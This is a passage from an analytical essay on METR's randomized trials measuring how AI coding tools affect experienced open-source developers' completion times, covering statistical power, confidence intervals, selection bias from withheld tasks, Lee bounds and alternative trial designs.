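The same formula gives the number of issues needed for other savings:

| True time saving | Issues needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4,500 |
| 10% | 1,070 |
| 20% | 240 |
| 40% | 46 |

Lijo calculates that a trial would need about 1,350 issues to detect a 10% increase in time. This is more than for a 10% saving, partly because a 10% increase is a smaller change on the log scale. These figures assume that the number of developers grows in proportion to the number of issues. At METR's rate of about 15 issues per developer, 1,070 issues would require about 70 developers. At two hours per issue and $150 an hour, the work would cost about $320,000, compared with roughly $74,000 for the early-2025 trial.

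METR's trial was easily large enough to detect the savings of nearly 40% that outside experts had predicted. It had an 80% chance of detecting a slowdown of 25% or a saving of 20%, but would probably have missed anything much smaller. With a standard error of 0.079, an estimated slowdown is statistically significant only if it is at least 17%. If the true slowdown was 10%, the trial would usually have failed to detect it, and any significant estimate would have been too high. METR's estimate of 19% is only just above the threshold, so the true slowdown could well be smaller.

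### Whom the interval covers

A standard error estimates how much the measured effect would vary if researchers repeated the trial, so they have to decide what would change in each repetition. They could redo the random assignment with the same 16 developers, or they could recruit 16 new ones.

| Method | What changes in the repetition | Early-2025 interval |
|---|---|---|
| Robust standard errors | Coin flips and chance events on each issue | +2% to +39% |
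| Standard errors clustered by developer | The developers as well | +1.6% to +39.0% |
| Two-stage bootstrap | The developers, and the issues of each one | Somewhat wider |
| Jackknife | The developers, with allowance for there being only 16 | −0.2% to +41.6% |

In the revised paper, Becker and colleagues use robust standard errors, which allow some issues to be more unpredictable than others but treat the errors on different issues as independent. The resulting confidence interval is for AI's effect on these developers. Becker and colleagues defend this choice by noting that they randomized issues instead of developers and did not choose the developers at random.

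Clustered standard errors treat the 16 developers as a random sample from a larger population and allow for similarity among each person's issues. Since each developer worked in both conditions, clustering matters mainly if AI helps some people and hinders others. Suppose AI reduces the time half of all maintainers take by 20% and increases it by 20% for the other half. Another sample of 16 could easily include 11 of one kind and five of the other, and the average effect would change with the mix.

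A bootstrap imitates repeating the trial by resampling its data at random. In the two-stage version, researchers draw 16 developers with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and then draw issues from each one's list. They estimate the effect in thousands of these artificial trials and use the spread of the estimates as the confidence interval. With so few developers to draw from, the artificial trials may vary less than real ones would.

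Lijo simulated this problem with 16 workers who each did 15 tasks and for whom AI's effect varied. Intervals that should have contained the true effect 95% of the time did so 88% of the time when Lijo bootstrapped tasks and 91% when Lijo bootstrapped workers. A jackknife, which re-estimates the effect with each worker left out in turn, reached 95%. The simulation measured the effect on ordinary means, so the exact rates may not apply to METR's regression.

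For claims about maintainers in general, the jackknife interval is the safest of the four, and it just includes zero. Even this interval supports claims only about people like those who volunteered, because no standard error can correct for who chose to take part. In practice, it matters little whether the lower end is −0.2% or +2%. All four intervals are consistent with either almost no effect or a large slowdown, and all exclude the 20% saving that developers believed they had achieved. In a post about how it presented the result, METR (2025) described the slowdown as less statistically robust than the gap between what people expected and what happened. It still led with the slowdown because it was confident that the trial had measured a real effect.

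### Checks on the analysis

Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown with several other regressions. One left out the forecasts, another used developers' forecasts of the time with AI instead of without it, and a third gave each developer a separate baseline, so that it compared each person's AI-allowed issues only with their own AI-disallowed ones. The estimate also stayed between a 14% and 23% slowdown under extreme assumptions about the review time of issues still unreviewed when the trial ended.

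These checks make it unlikely that one questionable analysis choice produced the slowdown. They are less able to rule out chance, because they all use the same developers and the same random assignments. If the AI-allowed issues happened to be harder in ways developers did not foresee, nearly all of the checks would still show a slowdown. Only a new trial could rule that out, but METR's late-2025 trial tested different tools.

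### Statistical criticism and replies

The day after METR published the result, Recht (2025) argued in *Are developers finally out of a job* that the trial could not precisely estimate AI's effect. He objected to calling it a randomized controlled trial because all 16 people worked in both conditions, with no separate control group. He also criticized the regression for assuming that AI has the same effect on everyone and that the errors are independent. He argued that because developers chose the order of their work, fatigue or practice from one issue could affect how long the next one took.

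METR randomized issues, so the AI-disallowed issues are the control group, and the objection about the control group is mostly a matter of terminology. The regression does not require AI to affect everyone equally. If AI halves the time for some issues and doubles it for an equal number of others, the estimated effect β will be about zero. That is the correct average on the log scale, even though it does not describe any individual issue.

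The order in which developers work on issues is a more serious problem. Becker and colleagues cannot rule out that developers tended to leave AI-allowed issues until they were tired. If so, β would be biased, and neither clustered standard errors nor a larger sample would remove the bias.

Recht would have preferred METR to report only the means and standard deviations of the times in each condition. That would have made AI look worse, because the difference between the raw means is 34%. He also asked METR to publish the data so that others could check the results. METR did, and its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) links to the data and to a statistical replication by an economist.

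Publishing the data also lets others study how AI's effect varies. Reinhart (2025), in *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, presents the dataset as a statistics exercise and suggests a hierarchical model, which could take this form:

log T = α + a + (β + b) × AI + δ × log F + ε.

Here, a is how much slower or faster a particular developer is than the average, and b is how much AI's effect on that developer differs from the average effect. The model estimates a and b for each person but pulls the estimates towards zero, especially for people with few issues. The estimated effect for someone who finished two issues and appeared to save half their time would end up close to the group average, while the estimate for someone with 28 issues would stay closer to their own result. Becker and colleagues estimated the effect for each developer separately, without this correction, and found a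 slowdown for 12 of the 16.

Estimating how often AI helped on individual issues is even harder. Suppose half the issues take 60 minutes without AI and half take 120, while with AI half take 70 and half take 130. The trial would produce these same data if AI added ten minutes to every issue, helping on none, or if it cut the 120-minute issues to 70 and lengthened the 60-minute ones to 130, helping on half. Lijo calculates that the early-2025 data are consistent with AI having helped on between 3% and 82% of issues.

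In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant finds it "quite plausible" that developers using early-2025 models slowed down on a selected kind of task while believing they had sped up. The participant objects mainly to broader interpretations of the result, but also thinks the trial's methods make it less clear-cut than it looks.

### Sorting the possible explanations

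Becker and colleagues considered 21 factors that might explain the slowdown (20 in the first version of the paper). Some are ways AI wastes time, and others are features of the trial that could bias the result. The rest either make these developers unusually fast without AI or make the AI less useful. Becker and colleagues sorted the factors by judgement, using surveys, interviews, screen recordings and comparisons between groups of issues.

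| Likely to contribute | Unclear | Unlikely to contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Over-optimism about AI | Overuse of AI because of the trial | Unfamiliar code editor |
| Familiarity with the repository | Unrepresentative issues | Forbidden AI use, or too little use when allowed |
| Large, complex repositories | AI increasing the scope of issues | Unfinished issues |
| Unreliable AI output | Order of work | Choice of outcome measure |
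| Unwritten knowledge about the repository | Who agreed to take part | Choice of regression |
| | Trading speed for ease | Outdated AI models |
| | Low-quality first pull requests | |
| | Below-average skill with AI | |
| | Waiting for AI | |
| | Not getting the most out of the models | |

The "unclear" category includes some explanations that critics take seriously, such as the lack of skill with AI tools that Willison emphasizes, and the possibility that the models could have done better with more computation. Developers typically had a model generate no more than a few thousand tokens, or pieces of words. Having several agents attempt the same issue and choosing the best result might have worked better, but the trial has no data on this. Low token use would not explain the difference from earlier trials, which found time savings even though their participants also used few tokens.

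Becker and colleagues think outdated models are unlikely to explain their result because developers mostly used leading models of the time. Developers finished most issues in February and March 2025, so this evidence doesn't cover later models.

### Evidence for the five likely causes

Over-optimism could explain why developers kept using AI when they were free to stop, since they believed throughout that it was saving them time. It does not explain why the tools slowed them down, so it can only be part of the explanation.

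**Familiarity.** One developer who was new to Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at points such as a commit) thought AI had saved them three hours. Another learned from Cursor about a testing function in their own repository. Such help is less useful to someone who already knows the code. This explanation fits the larger slowdown on familiar issues, where developers rated their experience at 4 or 5 out of 5.

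Becker and colleagues also report a larger slowdown on issues that required little documentation or other outside help, but they describe this rating inconsistently. On the form, 1 meant that the developer needed extensive documentation and 3 meant they could work entirely from memory, yet in the paper a 3 counts as a high need for outside resources. Reinhart also describes a 3 in the published variable as meaning many resources. The finding supports the familiarity explanation if the form's wording is wrong or someone reversed the scores before the analysis, but counts against it if the scores were mixed up in the analysis itself.

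**Large repositories.** One developer said that a change was too big for the AI, which "introduced as many errors as it fixed". Another watched it fail to apply an edit and start changing unrelated parts of a long file. Becker and colleagues point out that earlier trials found time savings on much smaller projects. But participants in those trials were also new to the code and worked on set exercises, so comparing those trials with METR's cannot isolate the effect of size. Comparing repositories within METR's trial would also be difficult, because it had only 14.

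**Unreliable output.** Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor generated. This figure comes from Cursor's records and excludes three developers who used their existing subscriptions. All the developers said they had to modify AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. When METR ran an agent without human help on a few of the trial's issues, the agent's code very rarely passed a manual review.

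A tool with a low acceptance rate can still save time. If each attempt takes five minutes to request and check, and developers accept 44% of attempts, an accepted change has to save more than about 11 minutes (5/0.44) to be worthwhile. It can easily save that much when the alternative is an hour of unfamiliar work, but not when an expert could write the change in ten minutes. Unreliable output and developers' familiarity with the code therefore reinforce each other, so it makes little sense to divide the 19 percentage points between them.

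Developers may have had to correct so much of the AI's output partly because it lacked knowledge they had never written down. This is plausible, but the only evidence is developers' own accounts.

### Why the subgroup results are only suggestive

Several of these explanations depend on comparing AI's effect in different groups of issues, which takes far more data than estimating the overall effect. If researchers split the 246 issues into two equal groups, the standard error of the difference between the groups' effects is about 0.158, twice that of the overall effect. For researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, AI would need to add 56% to completion times in one group and nothing in the other. METR collected familiarity ratings for only about half of the issues, so for a comparison within those, AI would need to add about 87% in one group and nothing in the other.

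Making many comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. If researchers make 20 independent comparisons and none reflects a real difference, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Becker and colleagues warn that their trial was too small to support so many comparisons and describe their analysis of factors as speculative.

METR randomized whether developers could use AI but not how familiar they were with an issue, so familiar and unfamiliar issues may also differ in other ways. For example, developers may be most familiar with the oldest and most complicated parts of their code. AI might then do badly on familiar issues because the code is complicated, and would do just as badly for a newcomer.

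Future trials could randomize some of the suspected causes. To test the role of unwritten knowledge, researchers could ask maintainers to write detailed notes about their repositories, then give the AI those notes on a random half of the AI-allowed issues. Detecting a 20% reduction in completion times from the notes would take about 240 AI-allowed issues, compared with the 136 in METR's trial.

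## When developers will not work without AI

A trial that randomizes access to AI needs developers who will do some of their work without it. This requirement caused only minor difficulty in METR's early-2025 trial. In the late-2025 trial, so many developers declined to join or withheld certain tasks that METR stopped trusting its estimates.

### The late-2025 trial

METR began the trial in August 2025 to see how AI's effect was changing as the tools improved. Of the 57 participants, 10 had taken part in the early-2025 trial and 47 were new recruits from a wider range of open-source projects. The data cover more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR again randomized individual tasks, but paid participants $50 an hour, a third of the earlier rate.

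| Group | Developers | Change in completion time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-2025 trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late-2025 trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late-2025 trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

By a rough calculation from the intervals, the difference between the returning and new developers is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

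The change since the early-2025 trial is harder to attribute to chance, because each later estimate is slightly more than two standard errors below +19%. But better tools are only one possible reason, since the developers, projects and pay also changed.

In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) say their central estimate is probably a "bad proxy" for AI's real effect on these developers. They still think AI was probably saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year earlier, but they base this mainly on conversations with participants and describe the trial's data as very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

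Other accounts of the trial are less cautious. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complains about posts that presented the 18% figure as a finding that AI boosts productivity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also goes further than the original announcement, saying the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration", although it adds that the method is now unreliable. The two estimates support the claim of acceleration only if the missing developers and tasks would have shown larger savings, as METR argues.

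### Three ways to lose developers and tasks

The trial lost developers and tasks at three points:

| What is missing | When it was lost | What METR reported | Trace in the trial's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers who declined to join | Before assignment | A growing share did not want to do half of their work without AI | None |
| Tasks that participants withheld | Before assignment | 30% to 50% of developers withheld some | None |
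| Tasks that participants left unfinished | After assignment | Some developers were less likely to finish AI-disallowed tasks | Description and condition |

One developer from the early-2025 trial was "torn" when METR asked them to return, because they wanted to help but liked using AI. A new participant avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

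In the survey, 30% to 50% of developers reported withholding tasks, but METR does not give the share of tasks they withheld. A developer who withheld one task in 20 counts the same as one who withheld half. METR believes that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the bias. Since 57 developers agreed to work without AI, Bowley overstates the problem in writing that developers will no longer do so.

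Losses before assignment are hard to notice because they affect both conditions equally. A task that a developer never submits is missing from both the AI-allowed and AI-disallowed groups. The two groups can still have the same number of tasks and the same average forecast, and every randomization check can pass. The comparison is then fair, but only for the tasks that developers were willing to submit.

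Economists have known about this problem for decades. Heckman (1991), in *Randomization and Social Policy Evaluation Revisited*, argues that supporters of social experiments implicitly assume that randomizing a programme does not change it. In METR's trial, the prospect of random assignment changed both who took part and what they worked on.

Heckman also gives an example of how much selection can matter. Starting in 1968, researchers in the United States ran experiments with a negative income tax, which gave poor households a guaranteed payment and taxed their further earnings at a constant rate. Many participants dropped out or did not comply. Simple comparisons of the groups suggested that the payments hardly reduced work. When the economist John Cogan reanalysed the data with methods that accounted for selection, he found a much larger reduction.

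Unfinished tasks can also make the two conditions less comparable. One participant in the late-2025 trial finished none of their AI-disallowed tasks, so their work appears only in the AI-allowed group, where it raises or lowers the average depending on how fast they are compared with their forecasts. If they usually take twice as long as they expect, AI will look slower than it is. Giving each developer a separate baseline in the regression removes this distortion, but this participant then contributes almost nothing to the estimate of AI's effect.

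### How withholding changes the estimate

Suppose developers have 100 tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI cuts the time by 5% on 60 of them and by 50% on the other 40. METR's regression averages the logarithms of completion times, so with all 100 tasks in the trial it would estimate an effect of

β = 0.6 × log 0.95 + 0.4 × log 0.5 ≈ −0.308,

which is a saving of about 27%.

Now suppose developers withhold 32 of the 40 tasks on which AI helps most. The trial has 68 tasks left, 60 with a small saving and eight with a large one. The estimate becomes

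β = (60 × log 0.95 + 8 × log 0.5) / 68 ≈ −0.127,

or about 12%. The estimate falls by more than half although developers reported every time correctly and finished every task they submitted. With ordinary averages, it would fall from 23% to 10%.

The estimate falls less if only some developers withhold tasks. If 40% withhold them at this rate and the rest submit everything, the estimate is 22%. The survey answer METR reported is therefore compatible with a modest or a severe bias.

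Selection can also hide progress. Suppose that a year later AI cuts the time on the same 40 tasks by 70%, and developers now withhold 38 of them. The saving across all 100 tasks has risen from 27% to 40%, but the trial's estimate has fallen from 12% to 8%. From the two trials, AI would appear to have become less useful. METR expects selection to get worse as the tools and developers' expectations improve, so repeating the trial every year could give a misleading trend.

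### The pay cut

METR thinks selection increased mainly because developers expected more from AI, and that cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour contributed less.

A simple calculation shows how the pay cut could have had this effect by itself. Suppose a developer values their time at $100 an hour and has a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. Outside the trial, they would do it with AI. If they submit it, there are two possible outcomes:

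- With AI allowed, they do the same two hours of work and METR pays them for it. They gain $100 at the lower rate or $300 at the higher one.
- With AI disallowed, they work 18 extra hours, which cost them $1,800. METR pays them for all 20 hours, which comes to $1,000 at the lower rate or $3,000 at the higher one. They lose $800 or gain $1,200.

At even odds, submitting the task loses the developer an average of $350 at the late-2025 trial's rate of $50 an hour, so they would withhold it. At the earlier rate of $150 an hour, they would gain an average of $750 and so would have submitted it, even with the same tools. The break-even rate is about $82 an hour.

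The break-even rate is lower when AI saves less. It is about $33 an hour for a task that takes one hour with AI and two without, so the developer would submit this task at either pay rate. The pay cut would therefore mainly remove the tasks with the largest expected savings, as higher expectations would.

METR bases its view of the main cause on interviews and surveys, and the comments it quotes are about working without AI and don't mention money. Becker and colleagues also found one participant reluctant to work without AI after the early-2025 trial, which paid the higher rate of $150 an hour. But developers who say they dislike working without AI might still do it at that rate. Nobody can use these data to separate the effect of lower pay from that of reluctance to work without AI, because the pay, the tools and most of the participants changed together.

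Researchers could separate these causes by randomly offering some developers $50 an hour and others $150, then comparing how many decline and how many tasks they withhold. If pay is the main cause, a larger budget would recover much of the missing work. By the calculation above, a developer whose pay at least matches the value of their time has no financial reason to withhold tasks. But developers also have deadlines, and some dislike working without AI so much that money may not persuade them.

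### Is the estimate a lower bound?

METR thinks AI probably saved these developers at least as much time as the trial measured. This is true if AI would have saved more time on the work missing from the trial than on the work in it.

Developers do not know how much AI would save on a task, so they can only decide which tasks to withhold by the savings they expect. METR's argument therefore depends on developers expecting larger savings on the tasks where AI really does save more. They can misjudge the size of the savings as long as they rank the tasks in roughly the correct order.

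If developers' expectations are unrelated to real savings, withholding tasks is much like dropping them at random and causes no bias on average. If developers expect larger savings on the tasks where AI saves less, the estimate is biased upward instead. In the 100-task example, if they withhold 32 of the 60 tasks on which AI saves only 5%, the estimate rises to 35%, above the true saving of 27%.

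The evidence on withheld tasks favours METR. Developers in the early-2025 trial were too optimistic overall about how much time AI would save, but it slowed them down less on issues where they had forecast a larger saving. A reanalysis of the late-2025 data finds a similar pattern. Both results depend on comparing small groups of tasks, so they are suggestive at best. The extreme cases are more persuasive, because a developer who expects a task to take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it could be badly wrong about both numbers and still have found a task where AI saves an unusual amount of time.

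The evidence is weaker for developers who refused to take part, because it has to come from comparing different people. METR says it is probably missing the most active adopters of AI. They may well gain more than others, since they have had more practice and have arranged their work around agents. But in the early-2025 trial, AI slowed developers with prior Cursor experience by about as much as those without it.

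People who report the largest gains may not have them, as METR found when it checked some of the highest estimates in its 2026 survey. Respondents' answers were broadly consistent with each other, and METR found anomalies serious enough to justify removal in only 3% of cases, but people can consistently overestimate their gains.

Developers may also avoid working without AI because it takes more effort, even if it is no slower. If they keep boring tasks out of the trial for this reason, the trial will underestimate the time AI saves only if AI saves more time on those tasks than on others. That is plausible for repetitive code, but it is a separate assumption.

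Other problems could make the estimate too high. Some participants told METR that they now chose tasks that suited AI agents, which would exaggerate the time saved on the work they used to do. If they also wrote fewer tests or less documentation with AI, part of the measured time saved came from doing less work. METR judges these problems, and the timing errors from parallel agents, less severe than the selection effects, but it does not estimate their size.

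Finally, even if selection works exactly as METR believes, chance still affects the estimate. The interval for new developers runs from 15% less time to 9% more. If the true effect on the tasks they submitted was 9% more time, AI could still have slowed their work overall, though by less than 9%. METR is probably right about the direction of the bias from withheld tasks, but the trial does not establish a minimum time saving.

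### A reanalysis with a rough correction

In March 2026, a writer posting as TFD on the Effective Altruism Forum used METR's data to look for signs of selection. TFD estimated that tasks took 6% less time with AI across the whole sample. Weighting METR's two separate estimates by their precision gives about the same figure, with an interval from roughly 16% less time to 5% more.

TFD then divided the tasks by the developers' own forecasts. AI reduced the time by 12% on tasks where developers expected it to save at least 60 minutes, and by 5% on the others. METR's lower-bound argument depends on this pattern, but TFD chose the 60-minute threshold after trying several approaches, partly because it made the difference between the groups larger. A threshold in minutes also favours long tasks. A four-hour task with an expected saving of 25% meets the threshold, while an 80-minute task with an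 expected saving of 70% does not.

For a rough correction, TFD assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable cases in the data. The calculation has three steps, shown here with rounded figures:

1. For missing tasks, TFD added the difference between the two groups of tasks (7 percentage points) to the overall saving of 6%, which gives 13%. The average of the two is 9.5%.
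2. For missing developers, TFD started from the largest saving estimated for any one participant, 25%, and made the same adjustment for tasks. The average of 25% and 32% is 28.5%.
3. The average of 9.5% and 28.5% is 19%. TFD reports a result of 20%.

TFD deliberately chose values that lean towards large savings and says that no calculation of this kind can truly correct for selection. Its assumption that half of the tasks are missing also has little support, because METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld at least one task, not the share of tasks withheld. But the correction could also be too small, because it assumes that the missing tasks resemble those in the trial where AI saved the most time, and developers may have withheld tasks unlike any they submitted. The participant with the 20-hour tasks, for example, expected AI to cut the time needed by 90%.

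It is more informative to show how the estimated saving depends on the withheld tasks. The table starts from a 6% saving on submitted tasks and gives the saving on all tasks, averaged on the log scale, under different assumptions about the withheld ones.

| Share of all tasks withheld | AI saves 20% on withheld tasks | AI saves 50% | AI saves 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 12% | 25% |
| 30% | 10% | 22% | 52% |

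The results range from 8% to 52%. The data cannot narrow this range because they don't include the number of withheld tasks or the time AI saved on them. The table also leaves out developers who declined to join, and including them would add uncertainty.

### What statistical bounds can repair

When outcomes are missing after random assignment, researchers can calculate the largest and smallest effects consistent with the data. Lee (2008) developed a widely used method for this in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, a study of Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. The government had randomly assigned applicants to the programme, but Lee could observe wages only for people with jobs, and the training affected who had a job. Comparing the wages of employed people in the two groups could therefore be misleading.

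Unfinished tasks in a coding trial present the same difficulty. Suppose METR assigns 50 tasks to each condition. Developers finish all 50 AI-allowed tasks. Ten take 30 minutes, 30 take an hour and ten take two hours, for an average of 66 minutes. They finish only 40 of the AI-disallowed tasks, and those 40 take an average of 75 minutes. A simple comparison of the two averages gives a time saving of 12%.

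Lee's method assumes that developers would also finish with AI any task that they would finish without it. About 40 of the 50 AI-allowed tasks are then ones that developers would finish in either condition, and the other ten are ones they finish only because they have AI. Nobody knows which ten these are, so the researcher tries both extremes:

| AI-allowed tasks included | Average time | Change in completion time |
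|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 66 minutes | −12% |
| All but the ten longest | 52.5 minutes | −30% |
| All but the ten shortest | 75 minutes | 0% |

AI therefore reduces the average time by between 0% and 30% on tasks that developers would finish in either condition. Accounting for chance variation would widen this range.

The method can give narrow bounds. In the Job Corps study, Lee estimated that 90 weeks after assignment the programme had raised wages by between 4.2% and 4.3%, even though wages were missing for about 54% of people. Four years after assignment, the results ruled out a fall of more than 3.7% or a rise of more than 11.2%. Bounds calculated without any assumption about who was missing ran from −75% to +80%.

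Lee's bounds become wide when the conditions have very different completion rates. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of working with AI, used them because many more people in the control group completed the tasks. On one task, the estimated effect was −4.96 points, with bounds from −7.01 to −3.34, so the direction was clear. On another, the researchers had to leave out 29% of the control group's results at each extreme, and the estimate was +0.77 with bounds from −1.58 to +1.90.

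Researchers can sometimes narrow the bounds by using information collected before random assignment. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains that applying the method within groups of similar people gives an upper bound no higher than the basic one. In a coding trial, researchers could group tasks by forecast length. If developers abandon mainly long tasks, they would then leave out only long AI-allowed tasks from the analysis.

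The assumption about which tasks developers finish may also be wrong. Okamoto (2023), in *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds*, notes that the assumption's validity is sometimes unclear and proposes a weaker version. In a coding trial, a developer might abandon a task they would have finished by hand after an agent makes a mess of the code. Some tasks would then be missing only from the AI-allowed condition and others only from the AI-disallowed one.

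In the early-2025 trial, developers ran out of time for six AI-allowed issues and seven AI-disallowed ones. Lee's method uses only the difference between the completion rates, so it would leave out two or three of the 136 finished AI-allowed issues. The bounds would be narrow, and too narrow if the six unfinished AI-allowed issues were of a different kind from the seven unfinished AI-disallowed ones.

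Even when the assumption holds, the bounds apply only to tasks that developers would finish with or without AI. *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (2023) calls such units, whose outcomes researchers would observe in either condition, "always-responders". The bounds give no information about tasks that developers would finish only with AI, which may be where AI is most valuable.

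Lee's method can't help with losses before assignment, whether developers withhold tasks or never join the trial. In the 100-task example, developers withhold 32 tasks and finish all 68 that they submit. Both conditions have a completion rate of 100%, so the method leaves out no tasks, and the upper and lower bounds are both 12%. The true saving across all 100 tasks is 27%, so reporting these bounds would give a false impression of certainty.

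### What to log

If a developer withholds a task from the trial, researchers cannot learn about it from the results, but they can ask the developer about it at the time. The necessary records are short, and most would take a developer a few minutes a week.

Researchers can count the developers who decline and ask them why, first with an open question and then with a list of reasons that includes pay, lack of time, screen recording and working without AI. They can also ask whether these developers would join for a higher rate, how much they use AI and how much time they think it saves them. If refusers and participants give similar answers to the last two questions, selection among developers is less of a worry.

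Developers can list all the work they plan for the next week or two before deciding which tasks to submit. For each task they withhold, they can record the reason and the same two forecasts they make for submitted tasks, the time it would take with AI and without it. They will probably do the withheld tasks with AI, so they can also record how long each one takes. Researchers can then estimate the missing time without AI from the developer's forecast. If a developer's AI-disallowed tasks usually take 80% of the forecast time, a withheld task forecast to take 20 hours without AI would take about 16. This estimate is much better than a guess, but it can't replace random assignment, because forecasts may be less accurate for the tasks developers most want to withhold.

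Researchers can also check these lists against the public history of open-source repositories. If a developer merges 40 pull requests during the trial and only 12 belong to submitted tasks, researchers can ask why the other 28 were left out.

If a trial reports how many tasks each developer was assigned and finished in each condition, other researchers can calculate their own bounds. Reviewing these counts every week would also let the trial's researchers contact a developer who has started to skip AI-disallowed tasks while there is still time to finish them.

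## Designs that reduce or remove the no-AI condition

Recording the tasks that developers withhold shows how much a trial is missing, but it doesn't make developers more willing to work without AI. After their reluctance undermined its late-2025 trial, METR listed several other ways to study developers. Some make the no-AI condition easier to accept, and others remove it.

### Making AI-free work rarer

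A developer who refuses to do half of their work without AI might agree to do a tenth of it without AI. The developer in the earlier example earns $50 an hour from the trial and withholds a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without, because they would gain $100 with AI allowed but lose $800 with AI disallowed. If the chance of AI being disallowed is one in ten instead of one in two, they gain $10 on average and have no financial reason to withhold the task.

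Unequal odds make the estimate less precise. If a share p of n tasks is AI-disallowed, the standard error of the estimated effect is

σ / √(n × p × (1 − p)),

where σ is the spread of completion times that forecasts don't explain. With as much spread as in METR's early-2025 trial, a trial needs n × p × (1 − p) to be about 60 for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% time saving.

| Share of tasks without AI | Total tasks needed | Tasks without AI |
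|---|---|---|
| 50% | 240 | 120 |
| 20% | 375 | 75 |
| 10% | 670 | 67 |

Lowering the AI-free share from half to a fifth removes 45 AI-free tasks and adds 135 tasks overall. Lowering it from a fifth to a tenth removes only eight more AI-free tasks and adds almost 300 overall. A share of about a fifth is a reasonable compromise unless AI-allowed tasks cost the researchers very little. The researchers could also pay a higher hourly rate for AI-free tasks only. This would compensate reluctant developers directly, but it would also reward them for working slowly on those tasks.

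### Short, intensive trials

METR suggests that developers would comply better in shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly at higher pay. Participants might set aside two or three days, list their work on the first morning and do it while a researcher is available to help. Giving up AI for part of one week is a smaller sacrifice than giving it up for half their tasks over several months. The researcher can also notice the same day if someone is skipping AI-disallowed tasks.

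A short trial makes it easier for developers to withhold tasks. A developer who dreads writing 40 similar tests by hand can leave them until the following Monday with little consequence, but would probably have to write them during a three-month trial. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking developers to list everything they plan to do in the next month and drawing the trial's tasks at random from that list.

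The result then applies to small tasks in the developer's own repository. Long tasks don't fit into three days, and reviewers may not respond until the trial is over. Having a researcher nearby could also make participants more aware of being studied.

### Tasks set by the researcher

If the researcher chooses the task, participants cannot withhold it from the trial. They also give up AI for only an hour or a day, so fewer should refuse to take part. However, the result applies to the chosen task, and usually to code that participants have never seen, so this design loses the distinctive setting of METR's trials, in which developers worked in their own repositories.

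Borg and colleagues describe one such experiment, a six-week trial at ANZ Bank with about 100 participants. Participants trained with GitHub Copilot for two weeks and then solved algorithmic problems in Python, finishing 42.3% faster on average with the tool. Those less proficient in Python benefited most. Maintainers working on their own code are highly proficient, so the figure is a poor estimate of the time they would save.

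In *Echoes of AI*, a two-phase experiment by Borg and colleagues, everyone in the first phase added the same feature to the same application. This set task gave the researchers many versions of the same work to pass on to the second group, which a trial of real issues can't easily provide.

The researchers registered their plan in advance. They timed the second group, checked how much of the code its tests covered, and scored the code with CodeHealth, a commercial measure from 1 to 10 that deducts points for more than 25 signs of poor structure. They found no significant differences. A Bayesian analysis suggested that any benefit to the second group was small at most and very uncertain, with weak signs of slightly better CodeHealth scores when the code's original author was a habitual AI user.

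In the first phase, the median completion time was 30.7% shorter for people using an AI assistant, and Borg and colleagues estimate a gain of 55.9% for habitual users. They call these findings observational and describe only the second phase as a randomized trial. The difference between habitual users and others is especially hard to interpret, because habitual users may be faster programmers even without AI.

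A trial in real repositories could borrow the second phase. Some weeks after developers merge their changes, researchers could ask another contributor to extend a random sample of those changes without saying which ones involved AI. The researchers would have to decide whether that contributor may use AI. Banning it would show how hard the code is for a person to work with, but allowing it would better show how much work maintenance will take in a project whose contributors all use agents.

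### Assigning developers and paying for abstention

If researchers assign each developer, rather than each task, to a condition, as METR also proposed, participants can organize their work as they normally would under that condition, including running several agents at once. Researchers can count or time everything a person does instead of relying on a list of tasks that could leave out the unpleasant ones.

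The drawback is stronger selection among developers, both during and after recruitment. Participants may quit once they learn their condition, and those who lose access to AI have much more reason to quit. The trial also needs more people to reach the same precision.

A crossover trial recovers some of that precision. Each developer works for two weeks with AI and two weeks without, in random order, and researchers compare each developer's two periods. Everyone must accept a period without AI, but nobody risks losing it for the whole trial. However, developers can save the tasks best suited to AI for the weeks when it is available. To detect this, researchers would have to collect each developer's task list beforehand and check which tasks moved.

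Researchers can also measure how reluctant each developer is to give up AI by asking for the lowest payment the developer would accept to work without it for two weeks. They then draw a price at random between, say, $0 and $2,000. If the price is at least as high as the developer's answer, the developer receives that price and must work without AI. Otherwise, the developer keeps AI and receives nothing. Economists use offers like this to value things that people don't normally buy or sell.

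Developers do best by honestly stating the minimum payment they would accept to give up AI for the two weeks. Someone whose true minimum is $1,200 but who asks for $1,500 will miss a $1,400 payment they would gladly have taken. If they ask for $1,000 and the random price is $1,100, they must give up AI for less than it is worth to them. Among developers who ask for $1,200, about 40% will lose AI, and only the random price determines which ones, so their work can be fairly compared with that of developers who gave the same answer and kept AI. Researchers on a small budget could carry out the offer for a random tenth of participants, since the others would still have a reason to answer honestly.

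People who would have declined an ordinary trial can take part in this one by naming a high price. The researchers learn how many such people there are, but they can't estimate AI's effect on anyone who asks for more than $2,000, because those developers always keep access to it. The price also includes the pleasure of using the tool, the inconvenience of changing habits and any mistaken belief about speed, so it doesn't measure time saved. For example, developers in the early-2025 trial would presumably have wanted payment to give up AI tools even though the tools were slowing them down.

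### Comparing one AI model with another

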